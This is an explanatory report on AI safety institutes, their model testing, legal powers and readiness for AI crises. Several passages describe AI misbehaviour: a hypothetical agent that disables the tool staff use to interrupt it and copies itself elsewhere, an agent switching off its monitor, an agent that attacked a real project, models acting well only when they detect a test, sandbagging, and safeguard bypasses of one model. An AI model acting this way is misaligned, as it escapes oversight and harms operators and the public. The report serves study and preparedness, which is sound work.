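# AI safety institutes and their international network: their roles in preparing for AI crises

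## What is an AI safety institute, and what would count as an AI crisis?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in 2023, and about ten other governments have since set up or announced one. The institutes vary in size, name and place in government, but they share the same core work. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, describe this work as evaluating AI systems, researching better ways to assess their risks, and passing information between governments, companies and universities.

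Most institutes cannot order a company to do anything. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which has a safety unit that does an institute's work. The Office also enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and can demand information from developers and penalise them.

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier moves fast, and other models catch up with it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on cyber tasks. They performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. A government may therefore have only half a year between a dangerous ability first appearing in one company's restricted product and becoming available in a model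 anyone can run.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The answers can differ. A model might be able to break into a server and almost never try it unprompted, but still do it when a user presents the request as a security exercise. A good result also does not certify that a model is safe, and Kore and Dhawan note that UK AISI does not declare any system safe.

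### How the institutes began

The British government created a taskforce on AI models in April 2023. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic promised Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the taskforce could examine their new models before release. That November, Sunak hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

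The British and American institutes started with different ideas of their job. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site soon after the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, quotes the British mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. This is close to the job of an early-warning service. The American institute's task was to bring others together to develop standards for safety and testing.

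Japan followed in early 2024, then Singapore and Canada. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their efforts in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Four of those countries (France, Italy, Germany and Australia) had not yet announced a dedicated body. The table lists the main institutes and their nearest counterparts.

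| Jurisdiction | Name | Parent body | Founded or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST | 2023 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 2024 |
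| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office, through its safety unit | European Commission | 2024 |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | 2025 |
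| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 2025 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 2025 |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | None; a coalition of research bodies | 2025 |

India and China were not among the Network's founding members. The Indian government planned its institute as a hub that divides work among universities and other research groups, with no central laboratory. China's counterpart is an even looser coalition of existing universities and research institutes, so it only roughly fits the definition of a government body. Its members formed it partly to have a body that could talk to the foreign institutes.

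### New names and changed purposes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. Its remit excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kore and Dhawan trace the same shift in the institute's public documents, where "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" and mentions of "unequal outcomes" disappeared. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that this could leave a whole range of harms unexamined.

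The critics were right that UK AISI's remit shrank, but it lost only the work on bias. That loss matters less to a government worried about an emergency than to someone denied a loan by a biased system. The institute still works on alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if they don't), and it has published a large study of how chatbots persuade people. It has also grown from a little over 30 technical researchers in mid-2024 to more than 100 technical staff.

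The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that the center would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented this as the old core mission under a new name.

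NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute's current web page, still lists evaluations of dangerous capabilities among the institute's tasks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the same list includes assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Those are aims of trade and industrial policy, and the institute has to balance them against its testing work.

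The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed much less. In 2025, SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US innovation policy, reported CAISI's task list. CAISSI's list opens with almost the same wording, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

SI stands for "super intelligence". In technical writing, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives the new term the definition US law already uses for AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. That definition would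 include a simple spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

Usage remains inconsistent. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page given its present title nine years after it was created, still lists the agency's AI Risk Management Framework under the new heading. In recent US documents, "SI agent" and "SI incident" mean an AI agent and an AI incident, and do not imply superhuman abilities.

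### Incidents and near-misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or acts outside the limits set for it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts as harm injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment, according to *Name it to tame it* on the OECD's AI policy site. The harm need not be large. A chatbot that harms one patient by giving a wrong dose has caused an incident, and so has a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants.

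Such events happen all the time, and the OECD runs a monitor to track them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses the monitor's records up to the end of August 2026, finds that the events include harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. They are unpleasant for those involved but are handled routinely. Companies fix the fault, people sue, and a consumer agency or the police may step in.

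The second half of the definition, about limits, covers events that may have hurt nobody. These events have become important because AI systems increasingly work as agents, which operate software, write and run code, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, NIST treats the action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

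NIST also separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. But an agent that makes payments or moves industrial machinery without authorisation has caused a control incident even if it hasn't hacked anything.

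A near-miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. Suppose engineers discover that a supposedly sealed test environment has had an open connection to the internet for a week, and that one agent had begun to probe it. Nothing got out, but the engineers have learned of a weakness in their defences with much less harm than an incident would have caused.

### When an incident becomes a crisis

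An AI crisis is an incident, or a chain of incidents, that is too severe or moves too fast for ordinary procedures, so governments must make emergency decisions. They might have to decide whether to cut off a service that hospitals depend on, or whether to warn the public before anyone knows the cause.

No official term corresponds exactly to "AI crisis". The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) comes closest, with draft definitions of an incident, a serious incident and an "AI disaster". That scale is based on harm already done, whereas whether an event is a crisis depends on what governments have to decide and how soon. A biased benefits system may wrong tens of thousands of people over five years without ever requiring a same-day decision. An agent that is copying itself between cloud providers may have harmed no one so far, but somebody has to decide within hours whether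 to shut down the machines it is running on.

Nobody has settled when an AI incident becomes a crisis. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation has to come early enough for containment to work, which in practice means acting on incomplete evidence. But a clumsy response could itself turn a containable incident into a crisis. Japan AISI points out in its incident-response framework that people often cannot observe why an AI system did what it did. They may then fail to grasp how far the problem reaches and suspend far more than they need to.

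The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories also describe three ways a crisis could arise, though the last needs some adjustment.

An AI crisis could come from malicious use, where the model works as its users intend and the danger comes from the users. For example, a criminal group could ask a model to find a flaw in software that several hundred hospitals share, then use the flaw to lock all their patient records on the same night. Getting a model's help with a biological or chemical weapon is also malicious use.

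An AI malfunction can cause harm without anyone intending it. Malfunctions range from simple unreliability to loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. For example, an agent assigned to keep a power company's servers running might disable the tool that staff use to interrupt it, because interruptions count as downtime, and copy itself to other machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the manageable cases into accidental ones, which call for automatic circuit-breakers, and adversarial ones, which call for measures that escalate step by step.

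In the first hours, responders may be unable to tell a deliberate attack from a malfunction, because an AI agent directed by a hacker can leave the same traces on a victim's network as one acting on its own. They need to know which happened to decide whether to search for an attacker or get the developer's records of what the agent was doing and why.

Systemic failure arises when many services depend on the same system. If banks, airports and hospitals all rely on one AI model, a faulty update could stall them all at once, even if each had coped with its own small breakdowns before. Somani and colleagues warn of disruption that spreads across essential services and worsens existing weaknesses. The systemic risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are mostly slower effects on jobs and human autonomy, which could do great damage over a decade without producing an emergency. The risk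 of sudden failure is hard for an institute to detect in advance, because a model can do well in every evaluation and still be a single point of failure for much of an economy.

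## What do the institutes do before anything goes wrong?

In ordinary times, the institutes mostly test models. The best time to do this is before release (pre-deployment testing), while the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the model's safeguards. In November 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, and enough about the test is public to follow it almost from start to finish.

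### One test from start to finish

Most institutes cannot force a company to hand over a model, so they need an agreement before they can test one. The US institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the institute in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and promises job applicants "priority access to top models".

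The evaluators then need access to the model, and their results depend on which version they get. A public chatbot is trained to refuse harmful requests, and often has separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. If evaluators test only that version, a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past these protections. Developers therefore often give the US institute versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* explains. UK AISI likewise tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. Separate tests with the safeguards on measure how much skill and patience it takes to get around them.

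Next, the institute chooses a threat. For this model, hacking was an obvious choice. OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their abilities are, and its *Path to Astra* gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the top level for cyber. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. UK AISI had just built something relevant to the second condition.

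This was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself. The institute's early cyber tests used public hacking puzzles, which were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025). The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy has no such route, so a model had to discover a weakness the builders had overlooked (UK AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

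The evaluators kept the range disconnected from the internet, which was sensible because an agent under test at the institute had attacked a real software project that July. They tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and also ran two older OpenAI models on the range. The figures in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

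| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

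The evaluators then had to work out what the scores meant. Both Astra models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a misconfiguration by the evaluators that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold. The range had automated defences but no security staff, and it was smaller than most company networks. So the test shows that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold when no security staff are defending it. It is still unknown whether they could get in from outside or avoid a competent security team. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting from a foothold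 separately.

The results matter most to the developer, which can still change the product. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking help and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. It published its own safety assessment on 17 November, four days after UK AISI's testing ended. OpenAI might well have tightened the safeguards anyway, since it had rated the model Critical itself. UK AISI provided an outside check, which supported that rating.

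UK AISI lists informing policymakers among its tasks, but the public doesn't see how its results reach ministers, only the publications that follow. On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) with a technical report. The NCSC issued an accompanying warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

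Other institutes publish less. Knowledge Hub Media, citing NIST's announcement, reports that CAISSI (then CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that no company had released. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) was reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Unpublished results can still help the government that holds them, but hospitals and banks can't use them to prepare for threats.

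The Zero Energy test gave the British government very little warning of the model's release. OpenAI launched the model within about a week of the end of testing, and everyone else waited 18 days for the results. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, could also solve the range, so the ability existed before anyone had a test hard enough to reveal it. The test was more valuable as a warning that models with the same ability and no safeguards will become available later.

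### What other tests can reveal

A computer can check the result of a cyber test, such as whether the model got into a server, which is an advantage most other tests lack. Evaluators can also run the same tasks on each new model and track how scores rise. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. A year later, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

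Evaluators can't test biological or chemical misuse so directly, because they won't have a model help build a weapon. Instead, they might ask a model to find the error in a failed laboratory procedure, or compare how well novices do harmless lab work with and without its help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a recent set of tests produced by Scale AI in partnership with CAISSI, which should help US agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. A poor score on such a test is fairly reassuring, but a high score is harder to interpret, since someone who knows the right answers may still fail in the lab. A high score can still give early warning, because a would-be attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, which takes time and may attract attention.

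Autonomy tests check for abilities that would make an agent hard to stop. In April 2025 UK AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for signs that models are becoming able to copy themselves. To do that without permission, an agent would need to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find computers to run on, pay for them and avoid being shut down. Evaluators can test such steps one at a time in a sealed environment. If a model manages all but one of them, a government has some warning before a model can complete them all. The scores don't measure whether an agent would try to copy itself.

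Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get a protected model to help with something it should refuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI combined this kind of testing with hacking puzzles and cyber ranges when it assessed GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026. Safeguards can vary widely between models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, so an independent replication would be useful.

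Weak safeguards are probably the easiest problem to fix in time. A company can retrain a filter in days or weeks, while removing a dangerous ability from a finished model is much harder. But retraining the filter works only while the company controls the model.

### How long before anyone can download it?

OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-6.2 Astra, tighten its filters and ban customers. The lag between closed and open-weight models matters because a developer gives up these controls when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run a private copy, train it to stop refusing requests and pass it on.

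UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. In mid-2026, the evaluators looked for older closed models that performed as well as two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and measured the lag as the time between release dates.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest can be done by someone with a technical background who knows little about security, while the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus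 4.5, released five months earlier.

The upper end of the estimate comes from The Last Ones, an earlier cyber range with a planted route. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute puts less weight on this result, partly because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. A stall is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be bad at keeping a long plan going.

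The true gap may be a little smaller than the measured one, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker on a small budget could afford many failed attempts.

UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Only five months later, in September, Fasano and colleagues judged that the open model GLM-5.3 was, like Mythos Preview, strong at building complete attacks on software flaws by itself. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index from the research group Epoch AI and put GLM-5.3 slightly further behind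 than five months. Most recently, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi, whose weights came out in November, with the closed Mythos 5 from June. The two models did about equally well on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest one, and the institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

If this pattern holds, an open-weight model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy will arrive between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could come sooner, since GPT-6 Astra had the ability first. This is a rough extrapolation from hacking tests and doesn't cover biology or any other field, but governments can still plan around these dates. Four months is enough time to get urgent fixes installed in hospitals and power companies and to give their security teams access to the best closed models, but not to replace old computer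 systems across a health service.

Much of the useful work doesn't depend on knowing exactly when something will go wrong. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and attributed it largely to easily available hacking software and cheap, capable open models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

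Institutes can sometimes test an open-weight model before its weights are public. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The eleven days between the two dates left enough time to warn defenders but little time to do more.

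### What a clean result is worth

Showing that a model won't do something is much harder than showing that it can, which takes only one success. Suppose that in 5% of runs, an agent switches off the software that monitors it, and evaluators who don't know this test it 20 times. Each run has a 95% chance of being clean, so the chance that they see nothing wrong in all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

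They can also work backwards from a clean result and calculate how common the behaviour could still be. Call its true rate *p*. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The conventional upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *n* is large, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Twenty clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes 3,000. If each run were like a typical GPT-6.2 Astra solve of Zero Energy, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. Each would also take about 15 hours, and the institute tested that model for four days.

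Even a behaviour that occurs in only 0.1% of runs can be too frequent. If customers give an agent a million tasks a day, the behaviour will occur about a thousand times a day.

The same arithmetic applies to successes, but it matters less there. Twelve solves out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would worry a network's owner almost as much as 100%.

These formulas assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and the second assumption is often the weaker one. Evaluators who run a two-hour office task 300 times might learn a lot about such tasks but little about what the same agent does on the third day of a job, or when another agent gives it instructions. Failures in tests of ability also need cautious interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but UK AISI notes that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different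 prompts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If an agent behaves well whenever it detects a test, 3,000 clean runs don't show how it would behave in real use, and adding more runs won't help. More realistic tests might help, and evaluators can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although it may not write its suspicions down. A model could also do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging doesn't undermine Zero Energy's main result, because a model can't fake a successful break-in.

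### Work between tests

The institutes also build tools that others can use. UK AISI maintains Inspect, software for running evaluations. In August 2025 it added a toolkit for sandboxes, sealed environments where evaluators let agents act without reaching the outside world. In June 2026 UK AISI began publishing more of the software behind its own tests, so that other evaluators don't have to start from nothing.

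In May 2026 its researchers also published a report on how well people can oversee today's AI systems and what might make that harder. Another project, RealityTest, checks in five languages whether an AI system identifies itself as AI when a user asks.

Governments also need to know how quickly AI abilities are growing, which UK AISI estimates from collected test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

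The faster rate leaves less time to prepare defences. Suppose models can now manage a one-hour task, and a certain kind of attack takes eight hours. Models would need three doublings to reach it, which would take two years at the older rate but 14 months at the newer one. UK AISI passes such findings to governments and works with the NCSC, which turns them into advice for businesses. The institute has raised its cyber forecasts repeatedly during 2026, so a minister who relies on a briefing from last winter probably overestimates how much time is left.

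## How do the institutes differ from regulators?

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce binding rules. A food inspector who finds rats in a kitchen can close the restaurant that afternoon. When UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened network, the institute could tell OpenAI, ministers and eventually the public, but OpenAI still decided whether to launch the model.

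The EU's AI Office belongs to the Network, like UK AISI and CAISSI, but it is also a regulator. The table compares the powers of all three. Those in the last column formally belong to the European Commission, which acts through the Office.

| Power | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No, only by agreement | No, only by agreement | Yes |
| Test a model | By agreement | By agreement | Yes, and can require access |
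| Enter a developer's offices | No | No | No express power over model developers |
| Order a change or withdrawal | No | No | Yes, through a formal request backed by fines |
| Fine a company | No | No | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Declare an emergency | No | No | No |

### What the powers amount to

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can demand documents from developers of any general-purpose model and fine those that give incomplete or misleading answers.

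The US government once had a similar power. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report the results of safety tests on their largest models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and CAISI now depends on what companies agree to share.

The Commission can also require access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. Voluntary access may be no worse while companies cooperate. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, and a company under legal compulsion might hand over only what the demand specified. But a company can refuse the next voluntary test, and the institute cannot appeal the refusal.

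If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. A company that ignores the request faces a fine, which could reach €1.2 billion for a company with annual sales of €40 billion. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

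Withdrawal works for a model that runs on its developer's own computers. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can make the developer take down the download page, but thousands of copies may already exist. A regulator therefore has to act before an open-weight model is released, when it is likely to know least about the model.

None of the three bodies can declare an emergency, but an institute can supply evidence to those who make that decision. British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and the US president can declare a national emergency. In the EU, national governments hold most emergency powers.

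### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of advanced models before release without making it compulsory. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design the process, which works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold on it.
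2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

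The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public launch may be even later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of government access and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The order's third section also does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that skips the whole process does not violate the order.

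The review's benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen. The lack of a leading role for CAISI, the government's specialist in testing models, also limits what the review can detect. The order mentions CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as one of the bodies to consult.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role. The agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert could catch a mistake. The federation proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and leaving the final decision with the government. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. An extra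 assessor would take time, though, and the window is only 30 days.

On 3 August a White House official said that the government had finalised the tests, but gave no details of the metrics or of how agencies would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Officials met the companies the next day. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) then reported that lower-cost open models would be exempt, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Open-weight models have been catching up quickly in hacking, so an exemption like this could, within months, let through models with the same abilities that made a closed model worth reviewing.

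The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The campaign group Protect Democracy had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government withheld that document partly on the grounds that it was classified.

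The secrecy makes it hard to tell how voluntary the process is. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the review structure it builds. Allen (2026) goes much further in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without legal authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise claims in its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

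Both groups campaign on the issue, and the order's text contradicts the idea of a formal veto, but an informal one is quite possible. A company that hopes for government contracts might delay a launch after a phone call from the White House, and the public would never learn about the request.

### A dangerous finding one week before release

Suppose evaluators discover on a Monday that an American company's new model can, without human help, break into hospital networks from the open internet and lock patient records. The company plans to launch the model a week later. It will run the model on its own computers and keep the weights private.

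UK AISI would tell the company and pass the finding to ministers and the NCSC. No British official has a power designed to stop the release. The technology secretary could ring the company's chief executive and ask for a delay, or warn the public. Ministers could consider emergency regulations, which can prohibit specified activities, but they would have to show that an emergency was under way or imminent and that existing law was not enough. Even then, the regulations would bind only people in the UK. The company could still launch in California, and attackers anywhere could use the model against British hospitals.

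In Washington, CAISSI could tell the company and its own superiors but could not order a delay. The NSA's director could designate the model as covered, but that would allow only voluntary access. The president has other tools, including export controls and the Defense Production Act, but none was written for this purpose, and the company could challenge their use in court. Informal pressure would be quicker. Allen points out that the Trump administration has retaliated against AI companies before, and an executive who remembers this may comply with a request before finding out whether it is legally binding.

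In Brussels, the AI Office has the legal power to request a restriction, but little time to use it before the launch. The Commission would normally gather information, evaluate the model and hear from the company first, and a week is very short for all of that. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models on the EU market, so the Office would have a stronger legal position after the launch. The threat of a restriction might still persuade the company to postpone its European release.

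Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, have also promised to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under their own published framework. California's law similarly requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can sue one that doesn't. But the company judges the risks first, and a lawsuit would come months after the hospitals needed help.

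In all three cases, the company's chief executive is therefore the person best placed to stop the launch. A responsible one would probably do so on the test results alone. If the chief executive won't stop it, the institute may best use the week to help defenders prepare, which it can do without anyone's permission.

### Who must report an incident, and to whom?

Regulators also differ from institutes after a release, because the law may require companies to report incidents to regulators. The table lists the main AI-specific rules. Britain has no equivalent rule, so UK AISI hears about incidents from companies that choose to report them.

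| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
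| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers above the same training threshold | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
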